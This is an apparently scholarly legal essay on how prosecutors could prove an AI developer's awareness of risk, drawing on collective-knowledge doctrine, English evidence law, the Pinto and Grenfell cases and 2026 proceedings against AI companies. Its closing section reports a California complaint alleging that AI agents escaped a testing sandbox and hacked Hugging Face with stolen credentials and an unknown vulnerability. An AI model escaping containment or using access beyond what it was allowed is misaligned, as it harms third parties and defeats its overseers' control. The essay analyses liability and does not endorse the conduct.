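English law does not add together what different people in a company know. The Law Gazette wrote that a company could not be guilty of manslaughter if several directors each held "a few jigsaw pieces" of an obvious risk, and gave this as the reason no company had been convicted before a small firm, OLL Ltd, in 1994. Section 250 has not changed this, since it requires a senior manager who "commits an offence". It also requires an individual, so a result that an AI system produced and no employee read would not count as the company's awareness unless the law came to treat the system's conduct as the company's own.

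Splitting knowledge among employees protects a company less against a charge of recklessness than against an offence that requires full knowledge, because a person can be aware of a risk while knowing few of the facts. A head of safeguards who knows that 3% of attempts get through will usually have wondered what the people making them might obtain. A jury may also doubt that three senior people who worked on the same launch never discussed it.

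### Collective knowledge in the United States

American federal law is broader. Courts can attribute to a company the knowledge of any employee acting within the scope of their job, so the evaluator's awareness might be enough. Some courts also combine what different employees know, under the collective-knowledge doctrine. The leading case is *United States v. Bank of New England, N.A.* (1987), decided by the First Circuit, a federal appeal court.

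Banks had to report cash withdrawals of more than $10,000. On 31 occasions a customer, James McDonough, presented several cheques to one teller, each for less than $10,000, and received a single cash sum above that limit. The bank did not file the reports in time. The trial judge told the jury that if one employee knew one part of the reporting requirement, a second knew another and a third knew the rest, "the bank knows them all". The jury convicted the bank on 31 counts but acquitted McDonough and two head tellers. The First Circuit upheld the convictions and called the judge's direction "not only proper but necessary", because large companies divide knowledge among their staff.

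*The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm* explains that the doctrine exists because, without it, managers who wanted to break the law could separate employees into units so that nobody knew the whole story. Under the doctrine, a jury could combine the three managers' knowledge and might find that the developer knew its model was dangerous, that anyone could use it and that its safeguards sometimes failed.

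But prosecutors may not have needed the doctrine in the bank's case. A teller testified that one of the head tellers knew the withdrawals were reportable and once chose not to file a report because McDonough was "a good customer". Adding up what the staff knew was also not enough to convict, because the jury had to find that the bank acted wilfully, either through an employee or through "flagrant organizational indifference".

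Covington's *How DOJ Is Rethinking Corporate Crime Prosecution Tactics* (2026) reports that acceptance of the collective knowledge doctrine has "by no means been universal", particularly in civil cases. In one civil case, a contractor, SAIC, had promised the US nuclear regulator advice free of conflicts of interest while working for companies with a stake in the subject. The trial judge told the jury to combine all the employees' knowledge into "one collective pool of information". The D.C. Circuit (2010) set aside the fraud judgment because the jury could have held SAIC liable even if no individual knew of, or was recklessly unaware of, both the contract and the conflicting work. It quoted another court's objection to "piecing together scraps of 'innocent' knowledge". The ruling concerned a civil statute, so it did not overturn the First Circuit's approach to criminal cases.

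Academic critics have made a similar objection. NYU's *Getting Comfortable with Collective Knowledge* quotes Thomas Hagemann and Joseph Grinstein, who warned in 1997 that the rule "could in fact punish a company for its negligence". Diamantis, in *Functional Corporate Knowledge*, criticises the law for applying the same doctrine to every corporation, although the practical importance of knowledge varies with a company's size and industry.

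The negligence objection would be especially strong in England. If the three managers had talked to each other, at least one would have recognised the danger, so convicting the company would punish it for what its staff should have realised. That is close to the objective recklessness that the House of Lords abandoned in *R v G*. English law can still deal with some deliberate attempts to divide knowledge. A chief executive who keeps the evaluation and safeguards teams apart for fear of what they would conclude together already suspects a danger, and that suspicion can be enough for awareness. If the teams failed to talk because they were busy and worked in different buildings, the company would not be reckless, however dangerous the model was.

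## Proving awareness from internal records

Once prosecutors have found a senior manager whose awareness would count as the company's, they must prove that the manager was aware of the risk. Defendants seldom admit that they saw a risk, and an executive interviewed two years after a release may honestly not remember. The jury has to infer awareness from other evidence, and in a company most of that evidence is in writing.

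Under section 8 of the Criminal Justice Act 1967, a jury must decide whether a defendant foresaw a result by considering all the evidence and drawing whatever inferences seem proper. The jury does not have to conclude that the defendant foresaw the result merely because it was a natural and probable consequence of the defendant's actions.

### From a document to a state of mind

Suppose the prosecution's only evidence of awareness is the head of safety's assessment in the invented case. The jury would have to be sure of five things:

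1. The assessment is genuine, and nobody has altered it.
2. It describes a risk of the kind of harm that the offence covers.
3. The chief executive received it before approving the release.
4. The chief executive read and understood it.
5. The chief executive still believed there was a risk at the moment of approval.

If the five points were independent, a jury that was 95% confident of each would be only about 77% confident of all five (0.95⁵ ≈ 0.77). English judges do not express the criminal standard as a percentage, but few people would say they were sure at 77%.

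Prosecutors try not to depend on one document. In *R v Exall* (1866) the judge compared circumstantial evidence to a rope whose cords together may hold a weight that would break any one of them. An email, a calendar entry and a colleague's memory of a meeting might together make a jury sure that the chief executive knew of the danger, even if each left room for doubt on its own.

Internal records are rarely hard to authenticate, but they can be hard to interpret because companies use "risk" to mean many things. A form that rates a launch "high risk" may refer to bad publicity or a lawsuit, and "misuse" may mean spam. A server log can prove that an email reached the chief executive's account, but not that the chief executive opened the attachment. A reply, a comment in the margin or a question at the next meeting is much better evidence that the chief executive read it. Reading does not prove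 understanding, since an executive without scientific training might read "25-point uplift on the proxy task" without realising that it concerned pathogens.

An executive who understood a warning but sincerely rejected it would not have been aware of the risk, though one who merely thought the warning exaggerated probably would have been.

As the defendant, the chief executive can fill these gaps by giving evidence but does not have to. If they stay silent at trial, the jury may usually draw an inference from that, though it cannot convict on silence alone.

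### The records a developer creates

| Record | What it can show | What it cannot show by itself |
|---|---|---|
| Raw evaluation log | What the model did in the test, and when | That anyone read the log or thought the test realistic |
| Red-team report (by testers acting as attackers) | How the testers beat the safeguards and what fixes they wanted | That the weaknesses remained at release |
| Safety committee minutes | Who attended and what they decided | What each member believed |
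| Risk report | The safety team's considered opinion of the danger | That the person approving the release read beyond the summary |
| Sign-off form | Who approved the release, when, and on what stated basis | That the signatory had read the supporting documents |
| Chat messages | People's unguarded reactions at the time | Whether the writer was joking or had the full facts |
| Dissenting memo | That a particular person gave a warning | That the recipient agreed with it |
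| System card | What the company knew and chose to publish | What the approver knew, or what the company left out |

Red-team reports tend to sound alarming because the company hired the testers to find faults. A jury should not read a list of successful attacks as a prediction that criminals will repeat them. Minutes tend to sound bland because somebody usually writes them up afterwards, knowing that others may read them. An entry such as "the committee discussed biological risk" would help neither the prosecution nor the defence.

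A dissenting memo is most useful to a prosecutor when the recipient has replied to it. A reply such as "I think the proxy task overstates this" proves that the recipient read the memo and considered its argument. The reply may also help the defence, because it records an honest disagreement before anybody had a reason to invent one. If the dissenter had objected to every release for three years, colleagues may have stopped taking the objections seriously.

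A completed sign-off form may be weak evidence, whether the prosecution uses it to show that the signatory saw a risk or the defence uses it to show that the signatory had considered the safeguards and believed in them. *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier et al., 2025) cites research on Japan's nuclear industry before the Fukushima disaster, where formal compliance procedures continued while people overlooked "uncomfortable knowledge". Staff at an AI company could likewise complete every form without thinking about the danger.

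The AI system itself can also be evidence. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) proposes that courts treat a system's safety architecture as a proxy for the developer's standard of care, which could bear on whether a release was reasonable. It could also bear on awareness, because engineers build a filter for questions about pathogens only if they have thought that somebody might ask them. A prosecutor would still have to prove that the person who approved the release was aware of the risk too. The paper also treats a system's predictive processing as a proxy for foresight. This would not be enough under *R v G*, because a model's ability to predict an attack does not mean that an executive foresaw one.

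### The invented case as a file of five documents

Suppose investigators find the following documents at the developer in the invented case. The company released the model on 11 March.

| Document | Evidence of the chief executive's awareness | Evidence on reasonableness |
|---|---|---|
| 25 February: evaluation log showing 10% success without the model and 35% with it; only two evaluators opened it | Very weak | Very weak unless the figures reached the chief executive another way |
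| 2 March: red-team report showing that 3% of attempts got through; sent to a mailing list that included the chief executive | Weak, because nothing shows that the chief executive opened it | Mixed: it measures the weakness, but also shows that the company looked for one |
| 4 March: head of safety's assessment that serious misuse "cannot be ruled out", emailed to the chief executive | Fairly strong if the chief executive read it | Moderate for the prosecution, because it came from an expert |
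| 5 March: chat message from the chief executive to the product head: "Bio section is grim. Can we still launch on the 11th?" | Strong | Moderate for the prosecution, because it suggests that the date mattered |
| 11 March: form on which the head of safety certifies that the safeguards are "adequate for general release" and the chief executive approves the launch | Ambiguous | Strong for the defence if the certificate was honest |

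The chat message is the prosecution's best document because it shows that the chief executive read about the biological results within a day of receiving the assessment and found them troubling. The evaluation log contains the most precise measurement of the danger but is nearly useless against the chief executive, who never saw it.

The defence would rely first on the form, in which the specialist who had given the warning certified a week later that the safeguards were adequate. If the chief executive took "adequate" to mean that the danger was gone, they were not aware of the risk on 11 March, even if they had been on 5 March. If it meant only that the danger was small enough, the defence could still point to an expert's support for taking the risk. The jury would have to acquit if it thought either defence might be right.

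The verdict could therefore depend on what happened between 5 and 11 March. If engineers had closed the gaps and the testers had tried again and failed, the certificate would be good evidence of an honest belief. It would be much weaker evidence if nobody had changed anything and the product head had written "we need the word adequate by Tuesday". An executive who knew that the head of safety had signed under pressure could hardly claim to have relied on the signature.

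Kierans and colleagues argue that thorough safety documentation reduces a responsible developer's exposure to liability, and they recommend recording the trade-offs behind risk decisions and the reasons for them. Their argument mainly concerns negligence. In a prosecution for recklessness, a memo explaining why the benefits outweighed a 3% failure rate would show that the developer knew of the risk, but it would also be the defence's best evidence that the release was reasonable.

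### Hearsay and business documents

Courts restrict hearsay, which is roughly a statement made outside the courtroom that one side uses to prove that its contents are true. This restriction is less of an obstacle to proving awareness, because prosecutors who use the head of safety's assessment to show what the chief executive had been told are not relying on the assessment being correct.

Prosecutors would also want to prove that the danger was real, because public nuisance requires an actual risk. They could use the rule on business documents in section 117 of the *Criminal Justice Act 2003*. It requires that someone created or received the document in the course of their work, and that the original source of the information had, or may reasonably be supposed to have had, personal knowledge of it. Anyone who passed the information along must also have received it through their work. A risk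 report that repeats an evaluator's findings would normally qualify, even if nobody can now say which evaluator supplied them.

The judge can exclude a business document if its contents, its source or the way it was created make it unreliable. A chat message reporting what "someone in evals" supposedly thought might be excluded on that ground. Extra conditions apply to a statement prepared for a criminal investigation or expected criminal proceedings, such as a report written with the police in mind during an internal inquiry after an attack. The author must normally be unavailable, or unable to remember the details after so long.

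The chief executive's own damaging remarks are admissible against them under the rules on confessions. The *Criminal Justice Act 2003* also preserves the rule that an agent's admission can be evidence against the person or company the agent acts for. That rule might apply to a system card that staff published on the company's behalf.

Prosecutors might also want to show that the chief executive had dismissed similar warnings about two earlier models. If that behaviour was "reprehensible", evidence of it is bad character evidence, and the judge must exclude it if the defence objects and admitting it would make the trial too unfair. Evidence that the chief executive had only read the earlier reports would be less contentious, and might prove that they understood the jargon in the latest one.

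### Evaluations that no human read

A developer can have AI agents run and score its evaluations and summarise the results. If an agent finds that a new model gives substantial help with a dangerous task, and saves the result in a folder that nobody opens, the result may help to prove that the model was dangerous, but it does not prove that anybody knew of the danger.

Awareness is harder to prove when a person was only partly involved in reviewing the information. An employee who dismissed a warning on a dashboard may not have read it, especially if they were clearing many alerts at once. If an AI agent cut a 90-page report to five lines for an executive, prosecutors would need the exact summary the executive saw, because the agent might produce a different one if asked again.

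The hearsay rules do not apply to this material, because the Act defines a statement as something a person makes. Section 129 separately covers machine output whose accuracy depends on information from a person. Whoever relies on the output must prove that the information was accurate. If an AI agent marked the model's answers against a virologist's answer key, the prosecution would have to prove that the key was accurate.

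Courts also presume that a computer was working correctly unless there is evidence that it was not. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) explains that this presumption replaced a stricter statutory rule in 2000, under which the party using computer evidence had to show that the computer was working properly. The ministry reconsidered the presumption after the Post Office scandal, in which courts convicted hundreds of sub-postmasters on false evidence from the Horizon accounting system. It proposed that any reform should cover material generated by software, including AI, but not emails and messages between people, which are the documents most likely to prove an executive's awareness.

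Reform has been slow. Baroness Kidron asked in a March 2026 House of Lords debate how people could challenge computer evidence without proper access to the system that produced it (Parallel Parliament, *Victims and Courts Bill Debate*, 2026). In a prosecution of an AI developer, the prosecution would be the side asking for access, because the defendant would own the system. The Criminal Procedure Rule Committee's *1 May 2026 minutes* (2026) record that it approved, subject to consultation, draft rules to promote compliance with sections 117 and 129. *The Criminal Procedure (Amendment) (No. 2) Rules 2026*, which the committee made in June, left the rules on hearsay unchanged.

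None of this would tell a jury whether the evaluation was a good guide to the real danger.

### Obtaining the records

The police can ask a judge to order a company to hand over confidential business records, and in some circumstances can get a warrant to search for them. This is straightforward if the records are in London. If an American company keeps them in California, British investigators would probably have to ask the American authorities for help. In *R (KBR Inc) v Director of the Serious Fraud Office* (2021), the Supreme Court held that the Serious Fraud Office's statutory power to demand documents did not extend to a foreign company's documents abroad. The police use a different power, but the case shows that English courts are reluctant to assume such powers apply overseas.

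Legal professional privilege lets a company withhold some internal records from prosecutors. It protects confidential communications between lawyers and clients for the purpose of legal advice, and certain documents created mainly for litigation that is reasonably expected. The courts will not override it merely because the case is serious. A jury would therefore probably never see a lawyer's letter warning the chief executive that the model might help somebody poison a reservoir, even if that letter were the clearest proof of awareness.

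Routing safety work through lawyers, by copying them into emails or having a law firm commission the red team, would protect less of it from disclosure than a company might hope. A spreadsheet of test results does not become legal advice because a lawyer was copied in. A report that the company needed anyway to decide on a release does not have legal advice as its main purpose. If the company relied on litigation privilege instead, it would have to explain what litigation it was expecting before the model came out. The obvious answer is a claim by somebody the model had hurt, which would suggest that the company knew of the risk.

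Legal privilege protects communications but not the underlying facts, so prosecutors could still question the evaluators about what they found. It does not cover communications meant to further a crime. It also belongs to the client, which is usually the company, so a company that wanted to cooperate could waive it and let prosecutors use the communications against the chief executive.

Deleting a document may not remove the evidence. Under the 2003 Act, a party can prove what was in a document by producing a copy, "whether or not the document exists", and copies often survive in backups or on somebody else's phone. A policy of deleting chat messages after 30 days proves very little if the company adopted it years earlier, but it would be stronger evidence of awareness if the company introduced it the day after a bad test result. Destroying records to obstruct an investigation can also be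 a crime, perverting the course of justice. But an executive who deletes messages after an attack may be frightened by the attack, so the deletion is weaker evidence of what the executive foresaw before the release.

### Whistleblowers

An employee's testimony can often fill gaps in the documents. If an employee testified, "I explained the result to the chief executive, who asked me how many people it could kill", that would be evidence that the chief executive had received the result, understood it and believed it. The defence would ask whether the witness had a grudge, had misremembered the date or had mentioned the conversation to anybody at the time.

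If the employee will not come to court, their written statement may still be admissible, for instance if they are abroad and the prosecution cannot reasonably bring them to the trial. It may also be admissible, with the judge's permission, if the employee is too afraid to give evidence. The 2003 Act defines fear widely enough to include fear of financial loss, so it might cover an engineer who stands to lose valuable shares. The court must know who made the statement, so an anonymous account would not qualify under this rule. Company records that an anonymous employee leaked might still be admissible as business documents.

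English employment law protects workers who report suspected crimes or dangers to health and safety through the proper channels, and a confidentiality agreement cannot lawfully stop them from doing so. California has added specific protection for staff at AI developers, according to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025).

### Records that developers must keep or publish

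That protection is part of SB 53, a Californian law in force since 1 January 2026. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* lists the main documents it requires: a published safety framework, public reports on models' capabilities and risk assessments, and regular summaries of internal assessments of catastrophic risk. The summaries go to the state and cover the developer's internal use of its models, so they may not address the risks of public release. The California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025) explains that developers must also report critical safety incidents to California's Office of Emergency Services.

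The public can read the frameworks and the model reports, but the incident reports and risk summaries are exempt from California's public records law. A developer may remove trade secrets and security details from what it publishes, though it must keep the unredacted information for five years. The unredacted version could be the most useful of these records to a prosecutor.

*California SB 53* (ETO AGORA, 2025) defines a catastrophic risk as one that is "foreseeable and material". An employee who writes in a report that a release carries such a risk has foreseen it, and comes close to admitting awareness. But the report may have been drafted by someone in compliance, and prosecutors would still have to show that the person who approved the release agreed with it or had at least read it.

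A required record may also be missing. Nolan and Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, report that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleges OpenAI failed to publish risk ratings it had promised in its own framework. OpenAI says it is "confident" that it complies. Breaking California's AI safety law can lead to a civil penalty of up to $1 million, but a missing rating is poor evidence of recklessness. The company may have assessed the risk and kept the result private, or may never have assessed it.

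New York's RAISE Act is due to take effect on 1 January 2027. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 would have required developers to record their tests in enough detail for outsiders to repeat them, and to keep those records until five years after a model's deployment ended. The governor signed the Act that December after agreeing changes that brought it closer to California's law.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for records closer to what an English jury would need. The code is voluntary, but companies can use it to meet binding duties under the EU's AI Act, which the European Commission has been able to enforce since August 2026. Before putting one of the most capable models on the market, a company that has signed the code's safety chapter must normally give the Commission's AI Office a report on the model's risks and the company's reasons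 for considering them acceptable. It must also keep detailed records of its evaluations for at least ten years. The AI Office treats these reports as confidential, and English prosecutors have no automatic right to see them, but prosecutors could seek the company's own copy. That copy might show that the company had recognised a risk and why it thought the risk worth taking.

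## Prosecutions and lawsuits that relied on company knowledge

No criminal court appears to have weighed an AI developer's internal records. In other industries, though, prosecutors and investigators have often tried to prove that a company tested a product, found it dangerous and kept selling it. Two of the best-known examples concern a car's fuel tank and a tower block's cladding.

### State of Indiana v. Ford Motor Company

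On 10 August 1978, three teenagers were travelling in a 1973 Ford Pinto near Goshen, Indiana. The driver, Judy Ulrich, had just left a petrol station and slowed to check the fuel cap when a van hit the car from behind, according to the Fulton County Post's *Landmark 1980 trial against Ford put Winamac in spotlight*. The Pinto burst into flames, and Judy, her sister Lyn and their cousin Donna died of their burns. Ford had announced a recall that June because of the fuel tank, but the family received no notice until early 1979.

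A grand jury indicted Ford on three counts of reckless homicide, the first homicide charges an American carmaker had faced over a faulty design. Indiana law defined recklessness as a "plain, conscious, and unjustifiable disregard" of harm that might result, and the disregard had to be a substantial deviation from acceptable conduct. The prosecutor, Michael Cosentino, therefore had to prove what Ford knew. WRTV's *1980* reports that he promised the jury that two former employees and company documents would show management knew the fuel system was unsafe.

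The jury never saw much of this evidence. Partway through the trial, Judge Harold Staffeldt said he might have wrongly admitted a lot of evidence and that a higher court could overturn a conviction because of it. He then refused to admit several documents Cosentino considered crucial, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *Judge in Pinto crash case admits making key errors*. Many of the records he excluded during the trial concerned earlier Pintos, and Ford's lawyers had argued that only the 1973 model mattered.

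An AI developer could make the same objection to its evaluations of earlier models, since a test of last year's model may be poor evidence of how dangerous this year's model is. The results are much better evidence that the people who read them knew what to look out for.

The judge also restricted the period that the jury could consider. *The Case of the Exploding Pinto* (2017) explains that the jury had to decide whether Ford had been too slow in pursuing the recall during the 41 days before the crash. This was much narrower than whether Ford "knowingly sold a defective car", which is how the Christian Science Monitor's *Jury deliberates in Ford Pinto case* (1980) described the issue. The version of Indiana's law behind the charges had come into force only on 1 July 1978, years after Ford designed and sold the car. English prosecutors who relied on section 250 would have a similar difficulty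 with a model launched before 29 June 2026.

Ford argued that its fuel tank was much like those in other small cars, that it had done everything it could to carry out the recall, and that if anybody was criminally responsible, it was the van driver, Robert Duggar. An English court would probably give that last argument less weight than a similar argument about someone who misuses an AI model. The reasoning in *Kennedy* protects a supplier when another adult makes a free and informed choice, and Duggar hit the Pinto by accident.

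After several days of deliberation, the jury found Ford not guilty on all three counts. Jurors said afterwards that Ford had been negligent, but not to the degree that Indiana's homicide law required. An English jury might well reach the same conclusion about an AI company that had been slow to withdraw a dangerous model.

The jury that acquitted Ford saw only some of its internal test records and judged its conduct during a period when it was already recalling the cars, so the acquittal is poor evidence that such records cannot prove recklessness. *State of Indiana v. Ford Motor Company Revisited* (2002), which draws on interviews with 22 participants and observers, argues that the case had a lasting impact even though Ford won.

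### Grenfell Tower

In England, the fullest account of what manufacturers knew about a dangerous product has come from the public inquiry into the Grenfell Tower fire. The fire, in a west London block of flats on 14 June 2017, killed 72 people. A recent refurbishment had covered the building in aluminium panels with a combustible plastic core, and most of the insulation behind them was combustible foam.

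The inquiry published its final report in September 2024. It found "systematic dishonesty" among the companies that made and sold the panels and insulation, and their test records were central to that finding:

- Arconic made the panels. By 2005 it had test results showing that panels folded into box shapes, as they later were at Grenfell, burned far more fiercely than the same panels riveted flat. It obtained a British product certificate in 2008 without disclosing those results.
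- Celotex made most of the insulation. In 2014 it passed a large fire test with the help of fire-resistant boards in critical places on the test rig, and then left the boards out of its description of the test.
- Kingspan made a small part of the insulation. It had relied since 2005 on one successful test, although it later changed the product and further tests in 2007 and 2008 went disastrously.

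Arconic denies that it sold an unsafe product or misled anyone. Kingspan has accepted that it had serious failings in the past but says they did not cause the fire. The inquiry had no power to decide whether anybody was criminally liable.

The inquiry could read whatever it thought relevant, whereas the Pinto jury saw only what the judge admitted. The documents mattered more because several of Arconic's employees in France refused to give evidence. They will also matter in any trial. The Attorney General promised individual witnesses that prosecutors would not use their own oral evidence to the inquiry against them, but that promise did not cover the companies' existing emails and test reports.

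A developer that left a failed evaluation out of its system card would create a similar record. Hiding a result is good evidence that someone understood it and thought it mattered, but it does not prove that they foresaw injuries. A sales manager might conceal a bad fire test to keep customers while believing architects would use the panels only on low buildings. Convicting that manager of recklessness because they were dishonest would repeat Oliver J's mistake in *Cunningham*.

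The criminal investigation has taken longer than the inquiry. On 30 September 2026 the police gave prosecutors the last of their files, which cover 54 people and 20 organisations. Designing Buildings' *Grenfell investigation files passed to CPS* (2026) notes that the organisations include the housing ministry and the local council. The Crown Prosecution Service has promised charging decisions before the fire's tenth anniversary in June 2027.

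According to Hits Radio's *Grenfell fire investigators pass files on 20 firms and 54 people*, the possible offences are corporate manslaughter, gross negligence manslaughter, fraud, health and safety offences and misconduct in public office. Only the last requires recklessness in the *Cunningham* sense, and it applies to public officials, not manufacturers. Both manslaughter offences depend on a gross failure to take care. A jury could therefore convict a manufacturer over the fire without deciding whether anyone at the company had foreseen it.

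The Metropolitan Police's *Investigation into Grenfell Tower tragedy* describes a file on one company and its employees that stands almost seven feet high when printed. The covering report alone runs to 535 pages and refers to more than 1,200 documents. An AI company may produce as much documentation about one release, and may have replaced the model several times by the time investigators have read it all.

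### The American definition of recklessness

Many American states have borrowed from the Model Penal Code in writing their criminal laws. The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and academics, published the Code in 1962. Under section 2.02(2)(c), a person is reckless if they consciously disregard "a substantial and unjustifiable risk". Disregarding it must also be a "gross deviation" from how a law-abiding person would behave in the same situation, given the purpose of the conduct and the circumstances the defendant knew about.

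Section 211.2 makes it an offence to recklessly do something that "places or may place another person in danger" of death or serious bodily injury.

| | England | Model Penal Code |
|---|---|---|
| State of mind | Awareness of a risk | Conscious disregard of a risk |
| Size of the risk | No minimum | Substantial |
| Standard of conduct | Taking the risk was unreasonable | Taking it was unjustifiable and a gross deviation from law-abiding conduct |
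| General endangerment offence | None; public nuisance comes closest | Section 211.2 |
| Maximum sentence for endangerment | Ten years for public nuisance | One year |

The Cunningham and Model Penal Code tests are both subjective, so a developer that never noticed the danger would not be reckless under either. The Model Penal Code makes it harder to prove recklessness against a developer that did notice it. An executive who made a close decision badly might be reckless in England but could argue in America that the mistake was not a gross deviation from how a law-abiding person would act. The executive could also dispute whether the risk was substantial, as under Australia's federal code.

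Section 211.2 would suit a prosecutor better than any English offence because it does not require danger to the public as a whole. The words "may place" might also help if experts disagreed about whether the model could assist with a weapon, whereas English public nuisance requires the release to have created an actual risk. But the offence does not cover danger to property or data, so it would not apply to a model useful only for stealing money.

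### Investigations and lawsuits involving AI

Prosecutors have begun to investigate AI companies, and American states have sued them. Four proceedings from 2026 are the most relevant to what a developer knew. None has yet produced a finding that a developer was reckless.

| Proceeding | Kind | Subject | Latest reported stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Florida, from April | Criminal investigation | ChatGPT's answers to a man accused of a mass shooting | No charges against OpenAI |
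| Florida, from June | Civil lawsuit | Release and marketing of ChatGPT | In state court, with a request for an injunction |
| Paris, judicial stage from May | Criminal investigation | The platform X and its chatbot, Grok | Investigating judges in charge |
| California, from November | Civil lawsuit | OpenAI's internal testing | Complaint filed |

### Florida's criminal investigation

In April 2025 a gunman killed two people and wounded several others at Florida State University. A year later Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, opened a criminal investigation into OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. Uthmeier says the accused man, Phoenix Ikner, asked the chatbot which gun and ammunition to use and when he would find more people on campus (Michigan Public, *Florida AG launches criminal investigation into ChatGPT over FSU shooting*, 2026).

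OpenAI denies responsibility. *Florida launches criminal probe into OpenAI to see if ChatGPT is responsible* (Schneider, 2026) quotes a spokeswoman as saying that ChatGPT gave factual answers available from many public sources and did not encourage anything illegal. The company also says that after the shooting it identified an account it believed was the suspect's and told the police about it.

Florida's theory is that OpenAI may have been an accomplice. Under state law, anyone who aids, abets or counsels a crime can be as guilty as the person who commits it. In the Florida Attorney General's *Attorney General James Uthmeier Launches Criminal Investigation into OpenAI, ChatGPT* (2026), Uthmeier argued that if ChatGPT were a person, "it would be facing charges for murder". Because ChatGPT is not a person, a prosecutor would normally have to find the necessary state of mind in somebody at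 OpenAI. Prosecutors can use the chat logs to prove what ChatGPT told Ikner, but not what any employee expected it to tell him.

This theory would be even harder to establish in England, where, under *Jogee*, foreseeing a user's crime is not enough to make someone an accessory to it.

The investigation was still under way on 8 September 2026, when Uthmeier proposed new criminal penalties for companies whose chatbots take part in crimes. Espy (2026) reports in *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes* that Uthmeier wants to hold companies accountable for how they design and control the technology. He may doubt that existing law applies to OpenAI, or he may simply want a clearer offence or heavier penalties, so the proposal is weak evidence of how the investigation is going.

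### Florida's civil lawsuit

Florida also sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 1 June 2026, with claims including gross negligence and public nuisance. The state's central allegation is that OpenAI knowingly released ChatGPT while concealing serious risks. Uthmeier added that the company had suppressed internal safety warnings (Associated Press, *Florida sues OpenAI and CEO Sam Altman over allegations of marketing ChatGPT*, 2026).

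In an allegation especially close to the invented case, Florida claims that OpenAI rushed out its GPT-4o model to beat Google and that Altman personally overruled safety staff, according to Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*. If Florida proved this, it would have linked the warning to the person who made the decision, which is the hardest link to prove in many companies. A criminal court would still need to know what the staff had said, for example whether they warned that people would get hurt or asked for another week of testing without any particular danger in mind.

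The lawsuit also accuses Altman of "reckless and willful conduct". Waagmeester (2026), in *ChatGPT creators knew product would cause harm, Florida argues in lawsuit*, reports that the state wants to hold him personally liable and is seeking damages, penalties and court orders. A civil court could find against him without proof beyond reasonable doubt that he was aware of a risk.

OpenAI responded by describing its protections for children, including parental controls and a tool that estimates a user's age. It did not address what Altman knew when he approved GPT-4o.

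In September a federal judge sent the case back to Florida's state courts. Two weeks later Uthmeier asked for an order barring OpenAI from offering ChatGPT to children and from developing models without third-party guardrails, as Law360's *Fla. AG Seeks To Put Guardrails On OpenAI's Models* reports.

### The Paris investigation of X and Grok

French prosecutors are conducting a criminal investigation involving another AI developer, Elon Musk's xAI. Police searched the Paris office of X, Musk's social media platform, in February 2026. Some of the alleged offences concern xAI's chatbot, Grok. Indonesia Tribune's *Police Raid X Offices in Paris, Summon Elon Musk* (2026) lists allegations that Grok posted Holocaust denial and produced sexualised images of women and children. X denies wrongdoing and has called the investigation politically motivated.

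In May the prosecutor handed the investigation to judges and asked them to place Musk, the former X chief executive Linda Yaccarino and three companies, including xAI, under formal investigation. Musk had not attended an interview in April, according to Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026). Formal investigation comes before any decision to hold a trial and is not a finding of guilt. In late August the head of the Paris cybercrime section, Johanna Brousse, was still calling for Musk to be placed under formal investigation, as Noude (2026) reports in *Elon Musk : qui est Johanna Brousse*.

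The allegations about Grok mostly concern material the chatbot has already published, much of it illegal in itself, so prosecutors do not need a capability evaluation to show that it can produce such material. They may still need internal records to prove what Musk or other managers knew, and when.

### California and the Hugging Face attack

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI announced that its AI agents had escaped from a sandbox, a supposedly isolated testing environment, and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software vulnerability. Hundreds of them took part over about two and a half days, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed on 16 November.

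California's complaint accuses OpenAI of testing models "it knew to be dangerous" in a flawed environment without proper oversight. The lawsuit is civil and concerns internal testing, not the release of a model, though the allegation sounds like one of recklessness. The state claims unfair competition and public nuisance, and wants civil penalties, repayment of money that people lost and an order making OpenAI change its practices.

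OpenAI says the lawsuit appears to single it out over a problem that every major AI lab has identified. A spokesman said the company takes the problem seriously and has strengthened its safeguards since July (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

An English prosecutor who brought a similar accusation would have to prove more than the defendant's knowledge that the models were dangerous. Testing a model without its safeguards can be reasonable if the test environment is secure, so the important issue would be whether a senior manager realised that the agents might escape and harm somebody.

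California alleges that in the weeks before the attack, OpenAI "ignored or missed signs" that its agents had escaped. A civil complaint can combine the two allegations, but under *R v G* a manager who ignored the signs and one who missed them could receive different verdicts. The complaint also calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", but foreseeability alone would not be enough for a conviction under *R v G*.

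OpenAI says it learned that it had lost control only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. That would not by itself defeat a charge of recklessness, since a person can be aware that a sandbox might fail without knowing that it has failed. The company's public warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks, which go back nearly a decade, would help a prosecutor only a little, because they concern the technology in general and don't show what the company knew about this sandbox in July.

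The complaint also alleges that OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. The dates would be crucial. If 30 of those incidents happened before the attack and a research director had read about them, that director could hardly claim that an escape was unthinkable. But incidents that OpenAI discovered in September would not show what anybody knew in July.

### Records requested and withheld

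Florida's prosecutors demanded OpenAI's policies and training materials on users who threaten to harm themselves or others, and on reporting crimes to the police. These records could show that the company expected some users to be violent. They would be less useful for proving that an executive knew ChatGPT might help such a user. The published list of demands does not mention capability evaluations or release approvals.

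The list includes organisation charts naming the executives, department heads and senior managers on three dates, the last being the day of the shooting. An English prosecutor using section 250 would want the same charts, because they help identify whose awareness could count as the company's.

In its complaint, California says OpenAI has given it very little, answering its subpoenas with publicly available information, blog posts and redacted copies of "a few dozen external communications". Even unredacted, external communications seldom show what employees told each other. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes OpenAI as saying that it has engaged constructively with the attorney general's office and will continue to do so. No court has yet decided which account is right.

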